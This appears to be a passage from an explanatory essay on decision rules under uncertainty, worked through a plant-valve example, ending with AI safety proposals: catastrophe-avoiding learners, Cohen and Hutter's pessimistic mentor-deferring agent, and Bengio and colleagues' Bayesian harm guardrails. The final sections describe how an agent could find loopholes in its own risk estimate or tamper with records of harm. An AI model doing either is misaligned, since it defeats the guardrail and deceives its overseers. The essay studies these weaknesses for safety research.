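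Hurwicz meant the rule for agents who can't assign probabilities at all. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* presents a theorem of his, later refined with Kenneth Arrow, that seems to support ignoring every outcome between the best and the worst. The theorem assumes that the agent ranks actions consistently, that an action is at least as good as another if it does at least as well in every state, that it doesn't matter which state brings which reward, and that merging two states makes no difference if each action being compared brings the same reward in both.

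An example with three states shows how the proof works. Suppose one action earns 100, −3,000 and −3,000 in the three states, and another earns −3,000, 100 and 100. Each action earns the same reward in the second state as in the third, so the agent may merge those two states. The first action then earns 100 and −3,000, and the second earns −3,000 and 100. They differ only in which state brings which reward, so the agent must be indifferent between them. An action with one bad state out of three is therefore no better than an action with two, and any result between the two must be equally good.

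This is hard to accept, because the agent has to be indifferent between an action that earns 100, 100 and −3,000 and one that earns 100, −3,000 and −3,000, even though the first dominates the second. According to the same essay, the assumptions contradict each other if the agent must strictly prefer a dominant action. A manager with even a rough posterior should drop the assumption that it doesn't matter which state brings which reward.

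### A cap on the worst loss

Instead of choosing a weight, the manager can decide how large a loss she will tolerate and then look for the highest average among the actions that remain:

choose a to maximise: Σ p(s) × u(a,s), provided that u(a,s) ≥ −L in every state

A cap L of 250 rules out Fast, which can lose 3,000, so she runs Careful, which can lose 200. She would stop if the cap were below 200 and run Fast if it were 3,000 or more.

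Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, introduced this approach for plans that depend on data. They limit how far a plan's worst case may fall below the best guarantee, then choose the remaining plan with the highest average reward under probabilities guessed from experience. Stop guarantees 10, so capping losses at 250 lets the manager's worst case fall 260 points below the best guarantee. If her guessed probabilities are wrong, she loses some average reward, but the cap still holds.

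A cap is easier to explain to a board or a regulator than a weight. It also makes sense when losses beyond some point would bankrupt the company or break the law. But apart from the small effect on the average, the manager treats a possible loss of 249 as no worse than a loss of 1, and she rejects a possible loss of 251, however unlikely it is.

### A cap on the probability of failure

Engineers often limit how likely a failure may be instead of how bad it may be. Such a limit is a *chance constraint*:

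choose a to maximise: Σ p(s) × u(a,s), provided that the probability of failure is at most ε

If failure means any loss, Fast and Careful are equally likely to fail, because both lose only when the valve has seized, which has a probability of 1%. Under this rule, the manager runs Fast if ε is 1% or more and stops if it is less. She never runs Careful, although its possible loss is only one fifteenth of Fast's.

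The result depends on what counts as failure. If only losses above 250 count, Careful never fails, and she runs it whenever ε is below 1%. A chance constraint therefore works best when failures are about equally bad, or when everyone agrees where failure begins.

*Epsilon-Safe Planning* (Goldman and Boddy, 1994) gives two reasons to accept such a crude measure. First, although Goldman and Boddy regard maximising expected reward as ideal in principle, they think putting a number on every result may be infeasible or undesirable in risky engineering projects. Second, a limit on failure saves computation, because their planning programs build a plan branch by branch, working first on the branches that add most to the probability of success, and can stop once that probability reaches 1 − ε.

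The probabilities have to account for failures that share a cause. In one example, a skier can try a second road to a resort if the first is blocked. There is a 10% chance of a blizzard, and each road has a 10% chance of being clear in a blizzard and a 99.9% chance otherwise. Each road therefore has about a 9% chance of being blocked. If the planner treats the roads as independent, it calculates about a 0.8% chance that both are blocked. The true chance is about 8%, because a blizzard usually blocks both. If the limit ε is 5%, the planner would wrongly accept the plan.

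### Averaging over the worst cases

*Conditional value-at-risk* accounts for both how likely losses are and how large. The manager picks a fraction β, such as 5%, and averages the reward over the worst β of cases. For Careful, the worst 5% consists of the 1% chance of a seized valve and 4 percentage points of the 9% chance of a sticking one. The average reward is (1 × −200 + 4 × 50) / 5 = 0.

| Worst fraction β | Fast | Careful | Stop |
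|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −3,000 | −200 | 10 |
| 5% | −568 | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | −264 | 25 | 10 |
| 50% | 27.2 | 53 | 10 |
| 90% | 59.6 | 56.1 | 10 |
| 100% | 63.6 | 56.5 | 10 |

If she maximises this figure, she stops when β is below 6.25%, runs Careful when it is between 6.25% and about 82%, and runs Fast when it is higher. At 100%, the rule is the same as averaging over every state.

An equivalent formula makes the difference from value-at-risk clear:

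conditional value-at-risk = v − (average shortfall below v) / β

Here v is the value-at-risk, and the average shortfall counts zero for every state in which the reward is at least v. At β = 5%, Careful has a v of 50. There is a 1% probability that the valve seizes and the reward is 250 below v, so the average shortfall is 2.5. Dividing this by 0.05 gives 50, and subtracting that from v gives a conditional value-at-risk of 0. In the earlier example where running Careful with a seized valve earns −1,000,000, the value-at-risk stays at 50, but the conditional value-at-risk falls to −199,960.

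Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, showed how to define the measure when the possible results are separate values, as they are for the plant. They also showed that it is *coherent*, which implies that spreading a risk never increases the measure. Value-at-risk favoured putting all the investor's money into one plant, but this measure favours splitting it between two, because her average loss over the worst 5% of cases is 80 with one plant and 51.6 with two. For similar reasons, the Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for bank regulation, replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall, another name for this measure, in its rules on market risk to capture "tail risk".

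Conditional value-at-risk is also a form of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. It equals the lowest average an opponent could produce by multiplying the probability of any state by at most 1/β. With β at 10%, a one-in-a-billion state can therefore count as at most one in 100 million. Under Wang and Dobriban's rule, a one-in-a-billion state in which Careful earned −800 was enough to make the manager stop. The same state would lower Careful's conditional value-at-risk at 10% by less than a ten-thousandth of a point.

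This doesn't remove the problem of tiny probabilities, though. Pascal's mugger can't tempt the agent with an improbable prize, because the agent ignores its best outcomes, but he can still sway it with a large enough threat. At β = 5%, the agent gives that threat up to twenty times the weight that an averaging agent would.

Ignoring the best outcomes also has a drawback. A manager who judges options only by their worst 5% of outcomes would value Fast no more highly if running it with a sound valve earned 10,000 instead of 100. The usual remedy is to maximise average reward while keeping conditional value-at-risk above some floor. With β at 5% and a floor of −50, Careful meets the floor but Fast does not, so she runs Careful instead of stopping.

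### The trade-off curve

A weight or a cap picks one point on a curve that shows how much average reward each level of protection costs. Suppose the manager is again writing her instructions before the inspector reports. Of the nine plans that fix one action for each report, four do worse on both measures than some other plan. The remaining five are:

| Plan | Average reward | Average if the valve has seized |
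|---|---|---|
| Stop whatever the report | 10 | 10 |
| Careful after a pass, Stop after a fail | 47.2 | −32 |
| Careful whatever the report | 48 | −200 |
| Fast after a pass, Stop after a fail | 52.9 | −592 |
| Fast after a pass, Careful after a fail | 53.7 | −760 |

Moving from the first plan to the second raises the average reward by 37.2 points but lowers the reward by 42 if the valve has seized. Moving from the second to the third raises the average by only 0.8 and lowers the reward with a seized valve by 168. Most managers who saw these figures would choose the second plan, whatever weight they had in mind beforehand.

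The table also shows that a weight and a cap aren't interchangeable. If the manager caps the average loss in any state at 250, she runs Careful regardless of the report, because that gives the highest average among the plans that remain. No weight leads to that plan. A company with many plants could use the second plan for 70% of them and the fourth for 30%. That would average 48.9, with the same −200 for plants with seized valves.

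For more complex problems, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found a way to trace a similar curve. In *distributionally robust optimisation*, an agent considers all probability distributions close to its own and chooses the action with the best worst-case average. Gotoh and his co-authors let two things vary: the weights on rival hypotheses, and what each hypothesis predicts. They proved that, for small departures, the worst-case average is approximately

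average reward − c₁ × (sensitivity to the weights) − c₂ × (sensitivity to the predictions)

where c₁ and c₂ grow with the size of the departures allowed. Maximising the worst case therefore comes close to an efficient trade-off, in which no other action could improve one of the three quantities without worsening another.

Under a common measure of closeness, both sensitivities are proportional to standard deviations. The first reflects how much an action's average reward varies across the hypotheses. The second reflects how much the reward varies within each hypothesis, averaged over the hypotheses. In the example of the two engineers who disagree about corrosion, the estimates are 0.5% and 3%, with weights of 80% and 20%.

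| Action | Average reward | Spread across the hypotheses | Average spread within a hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 63.6 | 31.0 | 281 |
| Careful | 56.5 | 2.6 | 24 |
| Stop | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the manager doubts only the weights, she should prefer Careful once she subtracts more than a quarter of the spread across the hypotheses. This is equivalent to guarding against a weight of more than 30% on the second engineer. However much she doubts the weights, she should not stop, because Careful averages about 51 even if the second engineer is certainly right. Learning which engineer is right would reduce the spread across the hypotheses to zero, but the spread within the correct hypothesis would remain. More data of the same kind therefore can't remove the need for caution about what a hypothesis predicts.

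The first bit of protection often lowers average reward only slightly. Gotoh and his co-authors consider a seller who is unsure how demand depends on price. A price of $5 gives the highest average revenue, $12.50. By their formulas, a price of $4 lowers average revenue by 4% but cuts its sensitivity to the weights by about 36%. Near the best price, a small price cut hardly changes average revenue but immediately reduces the sensitivity. The manager has only three actions, so she can't make such small adjustments.

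Their formula is less reliable for large departures. A standard deviation rises with unexpectedly good results as well as bad ones, so subtracting a large multiple of it can make a free lottery ticket score lower than no ticket, which never happens with the exact worst-case average.

### Acting on noisy estimates

A central bank that wants to lower both inflation and unemployment has to estimate how interest rates affect them. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) studies how strongly a policy-maker should act on such estimates. In the paper's model, the loss is the sum of the squared distances between outcomes and their targets.

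Suppose a policy-maker has one target, an outcome they want to move by 1, and each unit of policy moves it by an unknown amount θ. The estimate of θ is X, with a standard error of σ. The *plug-in rule* treats the estimate as exact and sets policy at 1/X. The *cautious rule* sets it at X/(X² + σ²), which is the best choice on average for someone who starts with almost no idea what θ is. If σ is 1 and X is 3, the rules give 0.33 and 0.30, but if X is 0.1, they give 10 and about 0.1. Because the plug-in rule sets such extreme policies when the estimate is near zero, its average loss is infinite whenever θ isn't zero. If θ equals σ, it also does worse than doing nothing 31% of the time.

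Doing nothing has a fixed loss, and no rule has a better worst case. With one target, the cautious rule has an equally good worst case and otherwise does better. With two or more targets, doing nothing is the only minimax choice. The reason is that the policy might push two targets in opposite directions. If it moves one closer by aθ and the other away by the same amount, the loss is

(1 − aθ)² + (1 + aθ)² = 2 + 2a²θ²

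Any action then does harm, and a rule that responds to noisy data will sometimes recommend action. With at least two policy instruments as well as two targets, doing nothing is also the only choice that minimises the largest regret. Minimax regret therefore recommends doing nothing here, even though it made better use of the inspector's report than max-min did.

Montiel Olea and his co-authors nevertheless recommend the cautious rule. With a single instrument and normally distributed errors, they calculated that its average loss is never more than 10.4% above the loss from doing nothing, although the limit they proved is 16.9%. As the estimates become precise, the rule approaches the best possible policy. Hodges and Lehmann's approach favours rules like this, which accept a small, known increase in worst-case loss in return for a large gain elsewhere. The guarantee is weaker with more instruments,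 and for two, the proven limit on the extra loss is 87%.

Montiel Olea and colleagues also applied the rules to US monetary policy, where the 40 targets were unemployment and inflation in each of 20 quarters. The cautious rule's interest rate changes were about 71% as large as the plug-in rule's. In 10,000 simulated histories, the median difference in loss was close to zero, and the cautious rule did better only 49.8% of the time. But in rare cases the plug-in rule produced losses several times those from doing nothing. On average, the cautious rule reduced the loss by 10.2% of the loss from doing nothing, a benefit that the median doesn't show.

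These figures apply when the estimates are noisy but unbiased. If there may be a slight bias, doing nothing becomes the only minimax choice with one target as well, and the cautious rule's worst case gets worse at least in proportion to the possible bias. The researchers therefore advise policy-makers to use estimates with little bias, even if they are noisier. The results also depend on inaction having a known cost, as Stop does in the plant. If doing nothing could itself be ruinous, a bound measured against it offers little protection.

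### Counting catastrophes separately

In AI safety research, a model called *learning with catastrophes* measures reward and catastrophes separately. A catastrophe is an event so bad that it must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding through a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. An agent acts in a series of episodes, each earning a reward between 0 and 1. Its performance consists of two numbers: the probability that it ever causes a catastrophe, and its total reward if it doesn't. The aim is to do almost as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

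If only a burst vessel counts as a catastrophe, Fast has a catastrophe rate of 1% and otherwise averages 94.5. Careful has a rate of zero and averages 56.5, so the manager runs Careful. If the loss of 200 counts too, Stop is the only action left.

An ordinary learning system would have to cause catastrophes to learn to avoid them. In this model, the agent can instead consult a judge who looks at imagined episodes during training and marks the catastrophic ones. Before each real episode, the agent searches for situations in which it would cause a catastrophe, receives a penalty for each one it finds, and retrains until none is left. Searching every possible situation would take far too long. A practical version therefore trains a second system to find situations in which the first one fails, so the protection depends on how well the second system searches.

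The model also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever happens. This can't be true if the judge looks only at outcomes, since some events are beyond any agent's control. The judge is therefore supposed to mark an episode only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation it should have been able to handle. A human judge may not recognise such a decision when a powerful system makes it.

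Even in a simplified version with a few fixed actions, safety requires many checks. The agent can turn any step into a trial run, which earns no reward but reveals the risk. With one method, both the number of trial runs and the lost reward grow roughly as T^(5/6) over T steps. Ignoring other factors, that means 100,000 trial runs in a million steps. The method also needs a completely safe action and advance estimates of how often to check. These estimates must never be too low, and overall they can't be much too high.

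### Independence and consistency over time

The main objection to these rules is that most of them violate the independence condition or Savage's sure-thing principle, so an agent may make a plan and later want to abandon it. This happened in the warning light example to an agent with a range of probabilities, but it can also happen when every probability is known.

Suppose the manager maximises conditional value-at-risk over the worst 10% of cases. Before the inspector reports, her best plan is to stop whatever the result, which scores 10. Running Careful after a pass and stopping after a fail scores −6.8, because there is a 0.8% chance that the valve is seized but passes, and she then runs Careful. Once the valve has passed, however, Careful scores 25 and Stop scores 10, so she wants to run Careful. If she foresees this, she would give up as much as 16.8 points to cancel a free inspection.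 An averaging agent would never give up points to avoid information in this way.

Limits on the probability of failure cause similar reversals. If the manager may accept at most a 0.9% chance of a burst, she can plan to run Fast after a pass and stop after a fail, since the overall chance under this plan is 0.8%. But after a pass, the chance rises to 1%, so running Fast as planned would exceed her limit.

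Defenders of averaging also repeat their charge that a manager who adds a limit on bad outcomes is counting the bad cases twice. Ellsberg answered that a best guess may be too weak to rely on when the stakes are high, so an agent can reasonably prefer an action whose average holds up well if the guess is wrong. He also pointed out that his rule doesn't lead to circular preferences or to choosing dominated actions, and that many thoughtful people stand by their choices after learning which axiom they have broken. This is a good reply for an agent that distrusts its probabilities, but it gives less support to a manager who knows that the chance of a seized valve is exactly 1%.

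She could also apply the rule once, to the whole plan, and then follow that plan. This makes sense for a company that writes its safety rules in advance, and it preserves the limit the company chose. But after a pass, she would have to shut down the plant even though applying the same rule to what she now knows would lead her to run it.

Alternatively, the manager can work backwards, first deciding what she would do after each report and then using the value of each choice to assess the plan. *Deliberate Choice under a Lack of Confidence* (Traeger, 2022) builds caution into a step-by-step framework of this kind with only small changes to von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The agent attaches a degree of confidence to each probability distribution and may be more averse to risk where its confidence is low. It might therefore accept a gamble with well-established odds but refuse the same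 gamble if the odds were guesswork.

For the manager, working backwards gives values of 25 after a pass and 10 after a fail. The worst 10% of these values averages 10, which is also the value of stopping regardless of the report, so she no longer has a reason to pay to avoid the inspection. But applying the measure at every stage makes it harsher. With two stages, an outcome with an overall chance of 1% can determine the score, because it can be the worst tenth of the worst tenth. With three stages, an outcome with a 0.1% chance can do so, and an agent that receives many reports before it acts may therefore be almost as cautious as under plain max-min.

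## Whether the true hypothesis stays in view as evidence arrives

A restricted max-min rule protects the manager only if the true hypothesis is in the set of hypotheses she retains. An agent that keeps learning revises its set after every observation, so a run of misleading evidence could remove the true hypothesis just before it matters.

The two engineers who disagree about corrosion show how this could happen. The first thinks 0.5% of valves have seized, the second thinks 3%, and the manager gives their accounts weights of 80% and 20%. Suppose the second engineer is right, and the company opens old valves of this type one at a time. Most will be sound, and each sound valve slightly favours the first engineer's account, because sound valves are more common if that account is true. The weight on the second engineer's account will therefore usually fall for a while, until enough seized valves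 turn up to raise it.

### Keeping the hypotheses that fit the data

One way to build the set is to keep every hypothesis that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) does this with a likelihood-ratio test. In the test's simplest form, the agent keeps every hypothesis that gave the observations so far at least α times the probability that the best-fitting hypothesis gave them. If α is 1, only the best-fitting hypotheses remain, and a lower α keeps more hypotheses.

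With α at 0.1, the manager drops the second account if the first 91 valves are all sound, because that run is slightly less than a tenth as likely on the second account as on the first. If the second engineer is right, such a run has about a 6% chance. The account can return, because the agent repeats the test on its whole record after every observation. A seized valve is six times as likely on the second account as on the first, so if the 92nd valve has seized, the second account passes the test again, though too late if the manager has burst a vessel in the meantime.

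Epstein and Schneider mainly want to describe agents who know that they can't learn everything. In their example, an agent draws one ball from each of a series of urns, each holding five balls that are black or white. One is a "coin ball", whose colour is the same in every urn because a single coin toss settled it at the start. A new administrator supplies the other four balls for each urn and must include at least one of each colour. The agent can hope to learn the coin ball's colour, but not what the next administrator will do. Each of its hypotheses therefore combines a starting belief about the coin ball with an account of how every past urn was filled. For future urns, it allows for any filling that the rules permit.

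More data can make this agent less certain. Suppose three fifths of the draws are black. After five draws, an agent with α = 0.1 puts the probability of a black coin ball between 0.4 and 0.8. With α = 0.001, the range is wider after 20 draws than after five, because a longer record allows more extreme explanations. The range starts to narrow only after more draws.

Epstein and Schneider prove that the agent eventually becomes sure of one colour if the share of black draws settles down and one colour can explain that share better than the other. In this example, the agent becomes sure of black whenever more than half the draws are black.

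But that conclusion can be false. Suppose the coin ball is white and every administrator so far has supplied three black balls, so that three fifths of the draws are black. The draws then fit a false hypothesis better than the true one. Under the false hypothesis, the coin ball is black, and the administrators happened to add three more black balls to each urn from which the agent drew black, but only one more to each urn from which it drew white. The agent becomes certain that the coin ball is black, so it expects at least a 2/5 chance of black from any future urn. If the next administrator supplies only one black ball, the true chance is 1/5, which is worse than any chance the agent guards against.

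### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

An agent that uses the posterior, instead of fit alone, can give such tailored hypotheses little weight from the start. Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are *world-models*, which give probabilities for the next observation and reward. These probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent need not assume that any situation ever recurs or that it can recover from every mistake.

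At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates its posterior over the world-models by Bayes' rule.
2. It adds world-models to the retained set, most probable first, until they cover more than a share β of the posterior. With β at 0.95, Cohen and Hutter call the agent "95% pessimistic".
3. It applies max-min to *policies*, which are plans that fix an action for each possible history. A policy's worst case is its lowest expected future reward in any retained world-model, counting later rewards for less.
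4. It either follows the policy with the best worst case or lets a mentor choose the action.

The third step is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, with the retained world-models as the set of distributions.

A pessimistic agent acting alone would try almost nothing new and learn very little, so it sometimes defers to the mentor, who may be a person or a policy that people already trust. To decide whether to defer, the agent picks one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both were true. It defers if that reward is more than its own worst-case estimate plus a random positive amount.

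The agent also defers if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero. The people who provide the rewards must therefore keep them above some minimum, so that the agent can consider a reward of zero possible but never receives one. Otherwise it might keep deferring forever.

### Why the agent rarely causes an unprecedented event

Cohen and Hutter prove that for any event E that has never happened, such as a burst vessel, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time approaches zero as β approaches 1. If E happens, it is almost certainly because the mentor chose the action. The designers don't have to describe E to the agent, or even know how to.

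The proof compares the true world-model, μ, with a hypothetical model, μ_E, that is identical until E happens but gives zero reward forever after. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can distinguish them. The posterior of μ_E therefore stays a fixed multiple, c_E, of the posterior of μ.

The world-models outside the retained set have a total posterior below 1 − β, so the twin must be in the set if its own posterior is above 1 − β. Any policy that would immediately cause E then has a worst case of zero, because it would earn nothing in the twin. The agent will instead choose a policy with a worst case above zero, or defer to the mentor if there is none, so it doesn't cause E in either case.

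This protection fails only if misleading evidence pushes the twin's posterior too low, and the twin's posterior falls only when the truth's does. The chance that the posterior of the truth ever falls to a fraction 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k, for reasons that the engineers' example will make clear. This gives the bound:

probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time ≤ (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

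Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world-model, c_E is the twin's prior divided by the true model's, and 1 − β is the share of the posterior that the agent may ignore. The denominator is the twin's prior, which is the probability the agent initially gave to a world just like the real one except that E ends all reward. The agent is safe if the share it ignores is much smaller than this prior.

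Cohen and Hutter think w(μ) is less of a problem than it looks. The mentor could choose the first few thousand actions, and the agent could then use the resulting posterior as its prior. By then the true world-model might have a large share of the weight. But this can't raise c_E, because uneventful experience never distinguishes the twin from the true world-model. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, its first author, michaelcohen (2020), adds that the less simple E is, the higher β has to be. If the prior favours simple world-models, a twin that needs a complicated test for E starts with little weight.

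The theorem covers only events that an action causes at once. An action that makes a burst likely next month is a different event, and michaelcohen points out that checking for it may take more computation than checking for the burst. The proof requires a twin that can check for E within the time and memory limits that define the agent's world-models. If the check takes too long, the twin may not be among those world-models.

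The protection ends once E has happened, even if the mentor caused it, since the next ordinary reward refutes the twin. The agent is just as reluctant to cause a welcome event for the first time, because nobody tells it which events are bad.

### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that it defers falls towards zero, so its safety does not make it useless. With enough experience, every world-model in the retained set accurately predicts the results of what the agent actually does. If the mentor seems able to earn much more, the agent keeps deferring and learns what the mentor's policy really earns. Its worst-case estimate of the reward from copying the mentor then approaches the true value, and it chooses something else only if the worst-case estimate for that is at least as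 high.

These results apply in the limit and don't bound how long the agent takes to get there. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite-time performance guarantee for environments this general, and bounding the total lost reward is impossible because one early mistake may be irreversible. Appel and Kosoy could prove such bounds for tasks that start afresh in each episode, but those bounds don't cover lasting damage such as a burst vessel.

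The agent can also do better than the mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 0.5. In the long run, the agent will choose the better action more than half the time, however high β is. This is good for reward, but it means β doesn't control how closely the agent resembles the mentor. Cohen and Hutter offer a weaker assurance that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action the mentor never would, if it is simple enough to check whether the mentor would ever take that action.

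The same β may not make the agent both safe and useful. michaelcohen says it isn't clear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for the Alignment Newsletter in a comment on the post, doubted that a method which knows nothing about values can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. But he thought people underrated the point that aversion to risk in new situations could prevent much of the danger.

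### A cautious hypothesis for independent data

Unlike a complete agent, a guardrail only has to block actions that are too likely to cause harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) looked for an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true hypothesis, without knowing which hypothesis is true.

They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, it may go wrong when the correct member is in the minority. If it uses the highest estimate, it can't understate the danger. In practice some theories are more credible than others, so a guardrail should take their posterior probabilities into account.

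Bengio and colleagues first assume that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that hypothesis, then uses the probability of harm from the hypothesis with the highest product. For running Fast, the product is 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.4% under the first engineer's hypothesis and 0.2 × 3% = 0.6% under the second's, so the guardrail treats the chance of a burst as 3%.

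With enough independent data, the true hypothesis gains the highest posterior and keeps it. From then on, the guardrail does not understate the danger. If it picks the true hypothesis, its estimate of harm is exactly right. If it picks another, that hypothesis has a lower posterior but at least as high a product of posterior and estimated harm, so its estimate of harm must be higher than the true one.

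However, the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough. If the first 16 valves are all sound, the first account's weight rises just above 6/7, its product becomes the higher of the two, and the guardrail lowers its estimate from 3% to 0.5%. If the second engineer is right, this has a 61% chance of happening, and at the average rate at which evidence builds up, the two accounts would reach equal weight only after about 48 valves. The guardrail is therefore most likely to understate the danger early on, when the company has the least evidence.

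### When the data are not independent

Independent observations are also unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the inequality behind Cohen and Hutter's bound. They track 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true hypothesis. This ratio rises when the evidence is misleading.

Suppose again that the second engineer is right. The number starts at 1/0.2 = 5, and the company opens one valve.

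| Valve | Probability | New posterior of the second account | 1 / posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 97% | 19.6% | 5.103 |
| Seized | 3% | 60% | 1.667 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is exactly 5, because the common, misleading valves raise the number only a little and the rare, revealing ones lower it a lot. If the true hypothesis generates the data, this number never rises on average, whatever the rival hypotheses are and however the observations depend on each other. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *supermartingale*.

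Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a stock from which nobody can expect to profit. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy the stock, sell at that price, and profit on average. So the chance is at most 5%. In general, the posterior of the truth has at most a probability δ of ever falling below δ times its prior, for any δ the agent chooses. For the second account, the chance that its weight ever falls below 1% is at most 5%, however many valves the company opens.

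Without further assumptions, this limit is almost the best possible. Suppose the true hypothesis gives a particular first observation a probability of 5%, a rival gives it 100%, and the two make identical predictions afterwards. In the 5% of cases where that observation occurs, the true hypothesis's weight relative to the rival falls to a twentieth of what it was, and no later evidence can restore it.

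To use the limit, the agent ranks its hypotheses from highest posterior to lowest. It keeps a hypothesis if its posterior is at least α times the sum of that posterior and all those ranked above it. Suppose three hypotheses have posteriors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The second posterior is about 9% of the sum of the first two, and the third is 1% of the sum of all three. If α is 0.05, the agent keeps the first two hypotheses.

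Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (prior of the true hypothesis)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the truth stays in the set at every step. The reason is that its posterior probably never falls below δ times its prior, which is more than α, and the total it has to match is never more than 1. The highest estimate of harm in the set is then never below the true one. To have 95% confidence of keeping the second engineer's account, the manager needs an α below 0.01.

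They also prove a much looser limit that doesn't require a retained set. This guardrail is the highest product of posterior and harm, divided by δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. For the manager, that is 0.6% divided by 1%, so she could conclude only that the chance of a burst is at most 60%.

The condition on α depends on the prior of the true hypothesis, but the manager doesn't know which hypothesis is true. She therefore has to set α low enough for the least probable hypothesis she wants to protect against. As with a cut-off for states, her choice also depends on how finely she divides the list of hypotheses. If she splits the second account into ten equally likely versions, α has to be below 0.001.

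### If the true hypothesis is missing

None of these guarantees holds if the true hypothesis has a prior of zero. As Epstein and Schneider remark, an agent whose prior rules out the truth can never learn it.

In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, one that the coin favours heads and another that it favours tails to the same degree. Each toss supports one hypothesis over the other, and the balance of evidence never stops shifting between them, so the agent repeatedly goes from near certainty in one to near certainty in the other.

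If one of the false hypotheses is closer to the truth than the others, independent data lead the agent to settle on that one. This is better than swinging endlessly between hypotheses, but the closest one can still understate the danger. Suppose 1.3% of valves have seized. By the measure of distance relevant to Bayes' rule, 0.5% is closer to 1.3% than 3% is. The manager eventually drops the 3% hypothesis and runs Fast, although Careful has the higher average at 1.3%. She loses little on average, but her guardrail now relies on a chance of a burst that is less than half the true value, and opening more valves makes her more confident in that estimate.

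*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned online essay, argues that this weakness is fundamental. To know that the true hypothesis is on the list, someone would have to check that the system's model of the world is adequate in every respect that bears on harm. For a system that works in many open-ended fields, that is much the same problem the guarantee was meant to solve. The essay adds that the proofs fail if there are uncountably many hypotheses. It credits Bengio and colleagues with stating their assumptions openly, and treats the gap as work still to do.

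The point about numbering seems minor, since Cohen and Hutter note that even the set of all world-models that a computer could in principle approximate is countable. An agent with that list would miss the truth only if no program could approximate the real world, which also largely answers the main objection. But the true hypothesis may have a tiny prior on such a long list, so α has to be tiny too, and the retained set may include many alarming hypotheses. Some simple ones fit every observation but wrongly predict that harmless actions will cause harm. Bengio and colleagues list this first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate which actions are harmless.

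Letting each hypothesis leave some questions open also makes it more likely that the list includes a true one. Epstein and Schneider do this when they let the next urn be filled in any permitted way, and Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism does it too. Such a hypothesis is true if the world stays within the range it allows, but the agent has to guard against everything in that range forever.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set the problem aside in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* by defining safety relative to the posterior instead of the true state of the world. Their system estimates the posterior probabilities of statements, and withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above those of staying silent. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. But they concede that a bad prior,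 too little data or a poor set of hypotheses can make the posterior itself wrong, and their guarantee doesn't cover harm from such honest mistakes.

### If nobody can compute the posterior

The guarantees also assume an exact posterior. Cohen and Hutter give a way to approximate their agent, but it is practical only if the list of world-models is very simple. Bengio and colleagues hope that neural networks can learn to estimate the posterior quickly. But finding the retained set is much harder than estimating the posterior, and the guardrail must then search that set for the highest-risk hypothesis each time it judges an action.

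A complete hypothesis about the world may also be too large to handle. Bengio and colleagues would like guarantees for partial explanations, like the stories people tell before a dangerous decision about what could go wrong. michaelcohen similarly suggests having an adversary search for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad.

If the search misses such a hypothesis, the agent will act as though it had considered the danger and ruled it out. Random mistakes might be tolerable, but it would be far worse if the system that proposes the actions learned where the mistakes are. Bengio and colleagues also list this among their open problems, asking how to keep an agent from finding loopholes in the estimate of its own risk. The theorems don't help because they concern misleading evidence, not calculation errors that the system has an incentive to find.

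### If the records of harm are wrong

Even if the agent's list of hypotheses includes the true one and its posterior is exact, it still learns about harm from records. Bengio and colleagues compare two hypotheses that differ only in what "harm" means. In the true hypothesis it means that harm has occurred, while in the false one it means that someone or something has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, the evidence can't favour either hypothesis.

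Suppose the plant's log shows a normal day when a vessel has burst. The false hypothesis predicted that entry and the true one didn't, so the posterior moves towards the false one, perhaps by a lot. The limit on how far the true hypothesis's posterior can fall no longer applies, because it depends on the data coming from the true hypothesis, and here they come from a faulty log.

A small enough α offers a partial remedy. It will probably keep both hypotheses in the set until the records first fail, so the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the true hypothesis counts tampering as a harm. Like the protection that Cohen and Hutter's agent gets from the twin, this covers only the first time. It also works only against tampering by the agent, because a guardrail can refuse an action but can't stop a sensor from breaking by itself.

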